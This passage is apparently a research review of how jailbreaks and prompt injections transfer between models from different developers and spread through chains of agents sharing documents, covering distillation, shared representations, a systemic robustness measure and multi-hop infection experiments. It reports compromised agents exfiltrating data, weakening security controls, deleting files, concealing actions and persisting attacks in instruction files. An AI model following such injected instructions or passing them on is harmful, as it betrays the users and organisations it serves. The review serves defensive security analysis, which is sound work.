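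The study has two limits as evidence about mixing developers. First, all three targets are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none is among the most resistant. The automated search, which transferred best, succeeded on 5% of requests when Xu and colleagues ran it directly against Claude 3.7 and on none against OpenAI's o1-mini or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Second, the averages include pairs from the same developer, since Qwen and Llama models appear as both sources and targets. These results are useful for ranking attacks by how well they transfer, but they don't give the separate rate for each pair of models needed to study a mixed population.

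### From open-weight models to commercial ones

Attackers can study an open-weight model privately for as long as they like, so transfer from these models to commercial ones matters especially. The best-known claim of such transfer comes from Andy Zou and colleagues, who in 2023 used an automated search on open-weight models to find strings of text that jailbroke a model when added to a request. They called the strings universal because one string worked for many requests. According to Cai and colleagues, strings found on the open models Vicuna and Guanaco succeeded more than 85% of the time on GPT-3.5 and more than 45% on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 1.

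All those targets are long obsolete. Xu and colleagues got near-zero results with a related search method on newer commercial models, which suggests that developers have fixed much of that weakness. Universal attacks written by people have lasted better. Among the successful injections in the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 with nearly identical wording, which together worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

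A more recent approach learns which jailbreaks work on one model and uses those preferences to choose attacks on another. In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) used a bandit algorithm to learn by trial and error which of 70 known jailbreaks worked on a given model. Attacks chosen using preferences learned on Gemma-3-12B succeeded 87% of the time on the larger Gemma-3-27B, two percentage points below the rate when the algorithm trained on that model directly. Attacks chosen using preferences learned on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B succeeded 83% to 91% of the time on four Gemma models and a small DeepSeek model.

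The attack was less successful in the one commercial test, where preferences learned on Llama-3.1-8B worked 21% of the time on xAI's Grok. Shukla and colleagues call this result preliminary and report that the rate varied considerably with the model's settings and even the time of day. One source model and one target model are too few to show how well jailbreaks transfer from open-weight to commercial models in general. The 21% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often Grok complies with the same requests without a jailbreak. The study's 15 open-weight models did so 44% of the time on average.

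*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) transferred learned preferences between two open-weight models, Llama-3 and Mistral. It compared a cautious and an aggressive version of this attack with an existing method, WildTeaming, run on the same target. The aggressive version succeeded 55.5% of the time from Llama-3 to Mistral and 25.4% from Mistral to Llama-3. WildTeaming succeeded 25.2% of the time on Mistral and 8.8% on Llama-3, so the aggressive version's success rate was 2.2 times WildTeaming's on Mistral and 2.9 times on Llama-3. The raw rate is higher on Mistral because Mistral is easier to jailbreak. Raw rates are better for predicting spread, since it doesn't matter to users why their assistant was compromised. The comparison with WildTeaming is useful for working out whether the attack itself transferred.

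*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) tested malicious "skills" (packages of instructions that users add to coding agents) that steer an agent towards software the attacker has chosen. Many transfers succeeded more than 80% of the time, particularly among Alibaba's coding models, but success rates on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini were low whichever model the skills were optimised on. The paper argues that this wasn't a failure of transfer, because even skills optimised on Phi-4-mini itself worked only about 35% of the time, and concludes that model diversity alone can't mitigate the threat. The explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't weaken the case for including Phi-4-mini in a mixture, because a model that resists most attacks, including those optimised on it, slows an attack just as well as one that resists only attacks optimised on other models.

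Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer to the strongest commercial models. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), attacks developed on smaller open-weight models often failed on the largest open-weight one, which matches the competitions. But 40 attacks refined on a single open-weight model succeeded "at high rates" on closed commercial models without any adaptation, whereas Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the Qwen attacks worked on Opus 4.5. *ContextualJailbreak* tested jailbreaks typed into a chat, while Dziemian and colleagues tested instructions hidden in an agent's working material, so their competition is the better guide for a population of agents.

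The measured transfer rate can also depend heavily on the language of the attack. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) took one jailbreak that other researchers had tuned for GPT-4o and ran it on six models in ten languages. In English, it succeeded on 15% of 200 harmful requests with GPT-4o, 94.5% with Llama 3.1 8B, 99.5% with Qwen2.5 14B and none with Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4 had complied with 6% of the same requests without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak seems to have made it more cautious. But the same jailbreak succeeded on 47.5% of requests to Sonnet 4 in Swahili and 45% in Chinese, so a tester who worked only in English would have wrongly concluded that it did not transfer to Sonnet 4.

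### Attacks through images

Many models also accept images, and an attacker can alter an image's pixels to make the model misbehave. In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reported that they had largely failed to find such images that transferred between models, except very similar ones. This result favors using a mix of models, at least against image attacks.

Later evidence is less reassuring but still limited. *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest in which teams attacked known models with images, and the organisers added a hidden model in the final round. The team that led the first round finished fifth, while a team that ranked eighteenth rose to second after switching to a method designed for transfer. Success on known models was a poor predictor of success on the hidden one, but attackers who aimed for transfer seem to have made progress.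 The contest's scores aren't success rates, so they can't be entered in a transfer matrix.

*PAST2HARM* (2026) reports success rates above 50% when attacks developed against one image generator were tried on another. Those attacks were written prompts for generating images, so the rates are little evidence of whether a doctored picture in Alice's handover would affect Bob's assistant.

For agents, a more ordinary risk is text that appears in an image, since some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 16.2% of attempts in scenarios of this type, compared with 8.9% in scenarios where the agent used tools through text. For Opus 4.5, the rates were 1.1% and 0.6%. A transfer matrix built only from text could therefore miss a channel that some agents in the population use and that may be more vulnerable.

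### How errors in measurement favour one view or the other

Weak source attacks make transfer look rarer than it is, which favours the firebreak view. A tester who takes attacks from a public collection will include many that developers have already trained their models to refuse. A tester who collects them from the weakest model, the easiest to attack, will get something like the Qwen results, with almost no transfer to the strongest models. Testers can avoid this by spending similar effort attacking every model, including the most resistant, and giving each source its own row. Chat jailbreaks are also a weak substitute for injections. In the 2025 competition, attacks hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent.

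A lenient judge makes transfer look more common than it is. Suppose a judge wrongly counts 8% of failed attacks as successes. If the true transfer rate is 50%, the tester will measure 54%, which is close enough, but if the true rate is 1%, the tester will measure about 9%. The error therefore distorts low rates most, and those are the rates that would show that using models from different developers slows the spread of jailbreaks. On 300 answers that people had also marked, Xu and colleagues found that success rates from automated judges differed from the human figure by 0.3 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the judge. Some judges mistook an agreeable opening phrase for a harmful answer.

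A lenient judge can also understate transfer if it selects the source attacks too. Suppose 1,000 attempts on A produce 50 real successes, and the judge wrongly counts 8% of the 950 failures, or 76, as successes. If half the real successes work on B and none of the false ones do, then 25 of the 126 transfer. The judge wrongly passes about 8 of the other 101, so the measured transfer rate is 26%, while the true rate is 50%. Since there are usually few source attacks, it's worth checking each one by hand or running it several times.

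With agents, a program can often replace the judge by checking whether the agent took the forbidden action. Dziemian and colleagues did this in most scenarios but also required the agent's reply to hide what had happened. Only about 53% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmful actions and 24% of Opus 4.5's passed this second test, so the reported success rates understate how often agents were compromised. Counting the actions alone would roughly double Gemini's rate and quadruple Opus's, to only about 2%.

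The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack that works on B one time in ten has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent attempts. In the 2025 competition's follow-up tests, one attempt per scenario broke the agents' rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts did so in nearly all scenarios for most models. Shukla and colleagues' success rates averaged 97% when the algorithm could try five jailbreaks for each request. A careful tester reports both rates, because the single-attempt rate is the better estimate if Bob's assistant reads one poisoned handover, while the rate for several attempts suits an attacker who can keep sending documents.

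Companies usually buy products in which separate filters screen the model's inputs and outputs. Dziemian and colleagues asked developers to switch such filters off, so their matrix describes models without them. Filters can change which attacks transfer best. When Xu and colleagues put LlamaGuard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, in front of an open-weight Mistral model, it stopped 99% of the successful attacks from the automated search but only 21% of those that used several turns of conversation. If it stopped the same shares of transferred attacks, the automated search's transfer rate would fall from 43% to below 1%, while the conversational method's would fall only from 31% to about 24%.

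The forty assistants come from four developers, so a full matrix has 16 cells, 12 of them between developers. With 100 attacks from each source and five runs of each attack on each target, the testers need 8,000 runs, which an organisation of any size can afford. However, a measured rate of 8% from 100 attacks is compatible with a true rate between 4% and 15%, and a measured rate of 0% with a true rate of up to about 3%. The testers would also have to repeat the runs whenever a developer replaced its model. Because they run every attack unchanged, the matrix covers only attacks that reach Bob's assistant in their original wording, and Alice's assistant may have rewritten or dropped the instructions.

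## Why models from different developers fail to the same attacks

A transfer matrix shows how often attacks transfer, but not why. If an organisation choosing its next model knew why attacks found on Claude Opus 4.5 transferred so much better than those found on Qwen3 VL, it could make a reasonable guess about an untested model.

A developer's name is a poor guide to which attacks will work on a model, because it identifies who sells the model, not the data, weights and methods used to make it.

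### How separate products come to be alike

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, describe today's models as products of a "deceptively narrow technical stack". Developers share training data and designs, as Reid and colleagues pointed out, and they also use similar methods to train models to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. Two companies that teach refusal with similar examples may well leave the same gaps in what their models refuse.

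Some models also share weights, the numbers a model learns in training. When a developer publishes its weights, others can train them further. DeepSeek did this when it trained some of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on answers from R1, its own reasoning model. If a firm runs one of DeepSeek's Qwen-based models beside an ordinary Qwen model, the two may have started from the same weights even though they come from different developers.

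Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It's a cheap way to copy a strong model's abilities, and it links models that share no weights. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, people have trained open models from five developers on answers attributed to Claude Opus 4.5. They also cite evidence that a student can pick up traits from its teacher that aren't visible in the training text.

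Jailbreaks can pass even between models that have little in common internally, because the models all take the same text as input. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) distinguishes attacks on a model's input from attacks on its representations, the lists of numbers a model converts its input into. If two networks give the same output for every input but represent the inputs differently, any input that fools one must fool the other, but an attack on one network's representations need not work on the other. In the paper's experiments, attacks on representations jailbroke the language models they were made for but failed on others.

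The same distinction may explain why Schaeffer and colleagues had so much trouble finding images that jailbreak several models. Models share written language, but each converts images into internal numbers, called representations, with a separately trained component. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the study, therefore treats image attacks as attacks on these representations, which transfer only if the models' representations are aligned. A shared language makes transfer possible but doesn't explain why it is common between some models and rare between others.

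### Predicting transfer from strength and similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether transfer can be predicted from how strongly a jailbreak works on the source model and how similarly the source and target models represent ordinary text. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 prompts (33 known jailbreak methods applied to 313 harmful requests) ten times, and a judge model scored every answer from 0 (safe or useless) to 1 (fully harmful and helpful).

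A jailbreak's strength is the average of its ten scores, and its success is the highest of the ten. If nine answers score 0 and one scores 0.8, the strength is 0.08 and the success is 0.8. Repeating each prompt mattered because the scores for nearly one prompt in five ranged from 0 to 1.

To measure similarity between models, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representation of each one about 80% of the way through the network. For each instruction, they listed its 100 neighbours, the other instructions that the model represented most similarly. The neighbours of a request for a bread recipe might include other cooking questions, for example. They then scored each pair of models on each instruction by dividing the number of neighbours on both models' lists by the number on at least one list. If the models share 50 of their 100 neighbours, the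 score is 50/150, or 0.33.

They then used AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target model. AUROC is the chance that a random jailbreak that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than a random one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For each pair of models, they averaged the two scores, one with each model as the source.

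No pair with high similarity had weak transfer by this measure, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. High similarity is therefore a good warning sign of shared weaknesses, at least among these models, but low similarity doesn't show that two models will fail to different attacks. This is a problem for the firebreak view, because a buyer who picks dissimilar models may still get models with the same weaknesses.

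Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell and colleagues take as a sign that the relationship strengthens as models grow. But only six of the 20 models are that large, so the trend is based on 15 pairs, four of them within a family. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) described the result for all 20 models more cautiously, saying that similarity "loosely correlates" with transfer, and noted that pairs from the same family tend to be more similar. Shared family may therefore explain part of the correlation.

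A high AUROC also doesn't mean a high transfer rate. Suppose a target resists 99% of the prompts, and the 1% that succeed are exactly the ones that were strongest on the source. The AUROC would be perfect, but most jailbreaks that worked on the source would fail on the target. Similarity can help predict which attacks will transfer, but the number that do also depends on how resistant the target is.

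An audience member at Angell's talk raised a related problem. A Llama model would represent harmless text almost identically before and after refusal training, but it would comply with harmful requests before the training and refuse them after. The reply was that harmless prompts give a weaker measure of similarity, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. That seems a sound defence of the correlation, but the example still shows that two models can be alike on this measure and differ greatly in how easily they are jailbroken.

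### Training a model on another's harmless answers

The correlation might have some other cause, such as shared training data. Angell and colleagues therefore made one model more similar to another and checked whether transfer increased. They trained a Qwen model on a Llama model's answers, a Llama model on a Qwen model's, and a larger Qwen model on a Gemma model's. The teacher answered only harmless instructions, about 52,000 of them. The training data also included the student's own refusals of harmful requests, to preserve its safety training.

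Similarity rose sharply early in training and then levelled off. For the Gemma and Qwen pair it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distilling one model into another of the same family barely changed their similarity, presumably because they were already close.

Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This held for both the 33 known methods and the new jailbreaks that Angell and colleagues optimised on the student. The teacher never changed, so the increase can't be due to the teacher becoming more vulnerable.

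This is better evidence than the correlation, but it covers only three pairs, one set of training choices and one kind of optimised attack. A stricter test would train the same student on a third model's answers and check whether transfer to the original target rose less. The title of the version accepted for ICLR 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, is a stronger claim than three pairs can support, but the experiments do make it likely that shared representations are one cause of transfer.

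For a mixed population, this result means that a developer can bring its model's weaknesses closer to those of a rival's model by training on the rival model's harmless answers. Removing harmful examples from the training data wouldn't prevent this. If Alice's assistant ran on the student and Bob's on the teacher, an attack that worked on hers would be more likely to work on his than before the distillation. Angell and colleagues didn't measure whether several students of one teacher come to share weaknesses with each other. That situation is more common when many developers learn from a few leading models.

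### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues studied that situation with a new measure. A model's individual attack success rate assumes an attacker who makes a separate attack for every model, and a transfer rate assumes an attacker who uses the same attack on all of them. Real attackers fall somewhere between the two. The new measure, systemic adversarial robustness (SAR), depends on how many different attacks it takes to compromise a chosen share of a pool of models:

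SAR = (fewest attacks that together compromise the chosen share) / (number of models in the pool)

Suppose one attack compromises models A and B, another compromises C and D, and a third compromises E. Compromising all five models takes three attacks, so SAR is 0.6. Compromising 80% of them takes two, so SAR is 0.4. SAR would be 0.2, its lowest possible value, if a single attack worked on all five models, and 1 if every model needed its own attack.

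Finding the minimum number of attacks needed to compromise every model in a pool is impractical for large models. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead search for one attack that compromises as many models as possible, set those models aside, and repeat the search on the rest. This method can overestimate the minimum but not underestimate it, so a better attacker might need fewer attacks. Even if every search found the best attack available, the count for a pool of eight models could be up to about three times the minimum (1 + ln 8).

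They first tried the measure on small programs that recognise handwritten digits. It took substantially more attacks to compromise pools of programs that differed in design than pools that differed only in training data or random starting point. Next, they trained 20 varied programs on labels from a single teacher model. The number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of them fell substantially, although each program was about as easy to attack as before. This is their clearest evidence that a common teacher can produce shared weaknesses, though recognising digits is a very different task from refusing harmful requests.

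The main experiments used two pools of open-weight language models. One pool had six models, five Qwen and one Llama, and the other had eight models from five developers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained every model in each pool on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1 and then on text from Claude Opus 4.6, and measured SAR on 100 harmful requests at each stage. The table shows their averages converted back into numbers of attacks.

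| Stage | Six models: attacks to compromise all | Six models: attacks to compromise half | Eight models: attacks to compromise all | Eight models: attacks to compromise half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 3.3 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| After further training on Opus 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |

The pool of models from five developers was harder to break at every stage than the pool made up almost entirely of Qwen models. Before any distillation, breaking it took 0.68 attacks per model, compared with 0.54 for the Qwen pool. But about two attacks were enough to compromise half of its eight models, so five developers provided much less than five separate defences. Training on R1 hurt the varied pool most, and the further training on Opus hurt the Qwen pool most, so neither teacher is reliably worse.

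It's less clear that the decline comes from shared weaknesses. Further training can make a model easier to jailbreak even if the training data are harmless, and a weaker model takes fewer attacks to jailbreak whether or not other models share its weaknesses. Comparison with a pool trained for just as long without a common teacher would distinguish the two explanations, but the language-model experiments didn't include such a pool. The six models in the smaller pool were also base models without safety training, so testing them doesn't reveal whether different developers' safety training fails in the same places.

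Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues try to answer this objection with a third pool of ten small models. In that pool, SAR for 85% of the models fell by 15.0% during distillation, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%. SAR can fall faster than individual robustness even when models fail independently, so this gap doesn't by itself show growing overlap. Suppose each new attack compromises any given model 30% of the time, independently of the others. After *k* attacks, an average of 0.7^*k* of the models are still intact, so compromising 85% takes about 5.3 attacks. If individual robustness drops by 5.3%, from 0.70 to 0.663, the number falls by 13%, to 4.6 attacks. On these assumptions, most of the reported difference would appear without any overlap.

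The main attacks were also strings added to a harmful request and optimised with full access to the open-weight models, rather than instructions hidden in documents. The pools didn't include Opus 4.5 or other strong commercial models. The study proposes a useful way to measure shared weaknesses, and its digit experiment supports the idea that a common teacher creates them, but it provides little evidence about agents from leading developers.

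### Shared errors outside security

Economists and computer scientists worried about the risks of similar models before anyone was jailbreaking them. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the problem in 2021 under the name algorithmic monoculture. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) summarises their result that using the same scoring system as everyone else may seem best to each decision-maker, yet can leave society worse off than separate, noisier judgements would. For example, if every employer screens applicants with the same accurate software, an applicant it wrongly rejects is rejected everywhere.

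Cohen and colleagues studied when several models trained on limited data will all get the same case wrong. If *k* models each learn from their own independent data, and each fails on a case with probability *q*, all of them fail with probability *q*^*k*. But if the *k* models learn from only *t* independent data sets, the probability is *q*^*t*. For example, if five models each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all five fail is one in 100,000 with five independent data sets but one in 100 with two.

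They also distinguish errors due to chance in the training procedure from errors due to gaps in the data. Retraining can fix the first kind, but if the data contain no example of some rare group, every model trained on them may fail on that group. Their proofs concern programs that learn yes-or-no labels, not language models. The same thing could plausibly happen with refusals, though, if the examples that developers use to teach them rarely include some language or way of disguising a request.

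There is also evidence from working systems. Cohen and colleagues cite 2022 work by Bommasani and colleagues, which found that systems built on shared components tend to fail the same people. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of language models, Kim and colleagues' *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and Goel and colleagues' *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, and argue that correlated errors become more dangerous as models become more capable. The coding agents from different products that made the same geometrical mistake are another example of correlated errors.

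These findings don't show that the same models will fail to the same jailbreaks. A wrong answer to an ordinary question usually reflects what a model knows or can work out, while a jailbreak gets around its training to refuse. Developers can differ a lot in how well they do that training, so Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could make many of the same geometry mistakes and still differ widely in how often hidden instructions work on them. Shared errors suggest shared data or representations, and Angell and colleagues' experiments connect shared representations to jailbreak transfer. Shared errors are therefore a reason to test whether the same jailbreaks work on two models before relying on them to fail separately.

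### How many independent models a mixture is worth

A simple formula shows how much protection a mixture loses when its models' failures are correlated. Suppose an attacker tries an attack on *n* models, each of which falls with the same probability, and the correlation between any two models' failures is *r*. A correlation of 0 means that one model's fall has no bearing on another's, and 1 means that they always fall together. The variance of the share of models that fall is

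Var = (σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where σ² is the variance for a single model. For *m* independent models, the variance would be σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent models:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Five models with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.7 independent models. Each added model helps less than the one before, because the equivalent number of independent models can never exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation.

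| Correlation between models | 4 models | 5 models | 10 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |

The effective number is an approximation based on the variance of an average, so it describes how much the share of compromised models varies from one attack to the next. It doesn't give the chance that an attack compromises at least one model, or all of them, because different patterns of failure can have the same correlation.

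For example, suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of failing to any given attack. If all five fail or all five resist on half of the attacks, and they fail independently on the other half, the correlation between any two models' failures is 0.5.

| Outcome | One shared model | Five independent models | Five models, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one falls (first breach) | 10% | 41% | 25% |
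| More than half fall | 10% | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| All fall | 10% | 0.001% | 5.0% |

Correlation reduces the extra first breaches that the weakest-model view predicts, but it reduces the protection against total loss far more. The chance of total loss rises from 0.001% to 5%. If attacks instead vary by degrees, from useless to nearly universal (a beta distribution with the same correlation), the chance of a first breach is 21% and the chance of total loss is 2.4%. Total loss is much more likely than with independent models in either case, but its exact probability depends on the pattern of shared failures, which a single correlation can't capture.

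An organisation can estimate the correlation, *r*, from its own tests. If two models each fail against a share *p* of all attacks, and a share *T* of the attacks that work on one also work on the other, then *r* = (*T* − *p*)/(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and *T* at 55%, *r* is 0.5.

Using correlation to estimate how many independent models a pair counts as works poorly when one model is much stronger than the other, as Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL were in the competition. Suppose 1% of attacks work on the strong model and 20% on the weak one, and that every attack that works on the strong model also works on the weak one. The correlation is only 0.2, so the two count as about 1.7 models. Yet the weak model offers no protection against an attacker who has broken the strong one. Correlation is the same in both directions, but transfer often isn't, so the transfer matrix, which gives a separate rate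 for each direction, is a better guide for such pairs.

When the correlations differ between pairs but the models are about equally strong, the formula still works with the average correlation. Suppose that B, one of the four developers behind the forty assistants, distilled its model from A's, and that these two models have a correlation of 0.9 while every other pair has 0.1. The average over the six pairs is 0.23, and the four models count as about 2.4 independent models. Replacing B's model with one that has a correlation of 0.1 with each of the others would raise that number to 3.1 without adding a developer.

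## Measuring whether a compromised agent compromises the next one

A transfer test ends once the target model has followed or ignored the attack. If attacks found on A's model work on B's 55% of the time, as in the invented transfer matrix, Bob's assistant has roughly a 55% chance of being compromised if it reads the supplier's report. But it reads the handover instead, which may not include the attack's instructions.

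### The stages of a hop

For the attack to spread from Alice's assistant to Bob's, hers has to accept the instructions when it reads the report, keep them in its notes and later write them into the handover. Bob's assistant then has to read the handover and accept the instructions in whatever wording remains. If it accepts them but doesn't keep them, it may do some harm that day but won't pass the attack on.

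For a compromised assistant on A's model and a clean reader on B's, the chance that one document passes on the attack is

h(A→B) = keep(A) × write(A) × accept(A→B)

Whether a compromised agent keeps the attacker's instructions and copies them into a handover depends on its own model, while whether the next agent accepts the copy depends mostly on the next agent's model. A transfer rate estimates only the chance of acceptance, and not very well, because the copy may work less well than the original if it has lost some detail, or better because it comes from a colleague. If Alice's assistant always keeps the instructions and writes them into 40% of its documents, and Bob's accepts 55% of the copies, one handover compromises Bob's assistant 22% of the time. A transfer matrix would also not reflect the benefit of a model that readily accepts attacks but seldom repeats them.

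Early demonstrations of spreading attacks mostly skipped these difficulties. In 2024, Xiangming Gu and colleagues claimed in the subtitle of *Agent Smith* that a single image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast". Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that such attacks spread through shared memory that stores incoming text and images exactly, so the software copies the attack and the agent can't leave anything out. The same year, Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed instructions passing directly between models in connected systems. Both papers showed that chains were possible, but they predate every model tested in the 2026 studies and are little guide to current rates.

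### Spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* measured the separate stages in 36 simulated populations, which were workplaces and households. In each one, people asked their assistants to read, write and edit files over 10 to 20 time steps, and the assistants were linked only through those files. For each of the four models, the paper searched for one attack using 12 practice populations. The search took from 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B (an open-weight model from OpenAI) to 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The paper then ran each attack, unchanged, twice in each of the 36 populations, which were not used in the search.

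| Model | Clean assistants that accepted the attack on reading a copy | Chance that a chain continues for another hop | Runs that reached hop 4 | Average reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 71% | 24% | 38% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 84% | 44% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 93% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 76% | 98% |

Many chains stopped only because the simulation ended, including 65 of 69 with DeepSeek. The continuation probabilities in the table correct for this by counting a chain as cut short, rather than dead, if it was still spreading within three time steps of the end. Luna's chains died out with time to spare, and about half of those remaining ended every two hops.

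Reach here counts any assistant whose notes kept the attacker's goal. Some of those assistants had lost the instruction to pass the goal on, or had reworded it so much that it no longer worked. If we count only assistants that kept both the goal and a working instruction, reach is 32% for Luna and 71% for DeepSeek.

Once an attack was in an assistant's notes, it almost always stayed there throughout the checks, which ran for up to 15 time steps. Attacks were lost mostly when assistants wrote new documents. After being compromised, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS repeated the attacker's goal in about 85% of the documents they wrote, and Luna and Kimi did so about half as often. Using these figures in the formula, the chance of passing the attack to each reader is about 85% for DeepSeek (1 × 0.85 × 1) and about 29% for Luna (1 × 0.42 × 0.69). Luna's low rate of repeating the attack slowed it more than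 its resistance when reading, and a transfer test would have measured only the resistance.

Luna's continuation chance of 71% in the table is much higher than its 29% chance of compromising each reader, because a compromised assistant usually has more than one reader. With three independent readers, the chance of compromising at least one is 64%, and with four it is 75%. The continuation chance therefore depends on the workplace as much as on the model, and an organisation whose documents have one reader each would see shorter chains. For Luna and Kimi, reach in a single population ranged from 0 to 100%, even among populations with similar workloads, so a trial in one simulated office gives little information.

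Most of the goals in these runs were harmless, such as false beliefs about a user's preferences. A second set of runs is a better guide to jailbreaks because it used the same attacks to carry harmful instructions, such as weakening a security control or sending out confidential data. Luna's first breaches fell from 80% of runs to 56%, and its average reach fell from 38% to 27%. DeepSeek's reach fell only from 98% to 91%, and GPT-OSS's from 85% to 83%. These figures are rougher because there was only one run per population, but the gap between the models was wider when the payload was harmful, as the firebreak view would require.

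All of these rates depend on a service that the attacker ran. Compromised assistants sent their files to it, and it restored the attack's full wording before the next reader saw them. Without the service, on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a poisoned document caused a first breach in 38% of runs and reached 21% of assistants on average. The attack usually failed because assistants that held it in their notes left it out of the documents they wrote. They omitted it from 32% of documents at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, though few documents got that far. This version used a different model, a smaller search and a stricter count, so the drop isn't all due to the missing service. The result still suggests that ordinary summarising slows an attack considerably, whichever developers' models are involved.

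### A few widely read documents do most of the spreading

*Share-Borne AI Virus* also ran three larger populations of 30 assistants for up to 60 time steps, each with three poisoned files. The attack reached 60–80% of assistants with Luna, 77–97% with Kimi and at least 90% with the other two models.

From these runs it calculated the reproduction number for assistants compromised in the first 15 time steps, when most others were still clean. The number was 1.3 for Luna, about 1.6 for GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, and 2.1 for Kimi. Each figure is based on only 19 to 30 assistants, and Kimi's would be about 1.4 without one assistant that compromised 19 others. All four are above 1, the level at which an attack can grow, but the designers had arranged who shared files with whom so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone at once. The figures therefore don't show whether an attack would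 grow in a real office.

Of the compromised assistants, 53% compromised nobody, while the fifth that spread the attack most caused 69% of the hops from one agent to another. An agent's fan-out is the number of other agents that read what it writes while it is compromised. The three assistants that spread the attack most each had the highest fan-out in their runs. High fan-out made an assistant more dangerous to other agents but didn't make it more likely to be compromised. Among assistants with a similar amount of activity, the attack eventually compromised 93% of the well-connected ones and 92% of the rest.

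In a mixed population, it could matter a good deal which model runs the few assistants whose output everyone reads. If ten of the forty assistants run on a resistant model but mostly write private notes, they would do little to stop the attack.

One of the DeepSeek runs fits poorly with the view that a resistant assistant acts as a firebreak. An assistant read a poisoned file and never took up the attack, but the file stayed in circulation and three other assistants read it later. All three were compromised, and they and the assistants downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 compromises. In another run, a document written at step 5 kept compromising readers for 41 time steps. A resistant assistant doesn't stop others from reading the original file. If Carol's assistant ignores the instructions in Alice's handover but Carol forwards the handover to Dave, Dave's assistant is at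 the same risk as if Carol's had never seen it. Carol's assistant protects Dave only if he reads its summary instead of the original.

### Whether the sender or the reader fails

In the six-agent coding teams of Papadopoulos and colleagues, the first agent could message everyone directly, so most of the spread took only one hop. When it could message just one teammate, who could then reach the rest, far fewer agents took up the ideologies because the attack tended to fail at the second hop. The finding that an AI-supremacy ideology took hold in three models and failed in three others therefore mainly reflects whether the first agent could influence a teammate directly, much as a transfer rate does.

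In an experiment on longer chains, agents met in pairs. One agent carried the attack, and both had ten turns to act and exchange messages. The software then wiped their conversation, leaving only their saved files. Any newly compromised agent then met clean ones. A target counted as compromised only if its files both reflected the payload and would probably lead it to pass the payload on. If each meeting compromises the clean agent with probability *p*, an attack grows if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* clean agents.

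The payloads here were actions, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files. The first carrier compromised 61% of the agents it met, and nearly all its failures were refusals by the other agent. Later carriers succeeded in about 50% of meetings, calculated from the published breakdown. In roughly 28% of meetings the carrier failed to pass the attack on, and in 21% the target resisted. More than half of the failures in later hops therefore came from the sender, as with Luna's omissions.

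Some of those senders left out the attack and worked on a task in their files instead. Spread also depended on where a carrier had saved the attack. Carriers that saved it in their core instructions file, which their software loads at the start of every session, compromised 55% of the agents they met, compared with 17% for those that saved it elsewhere.

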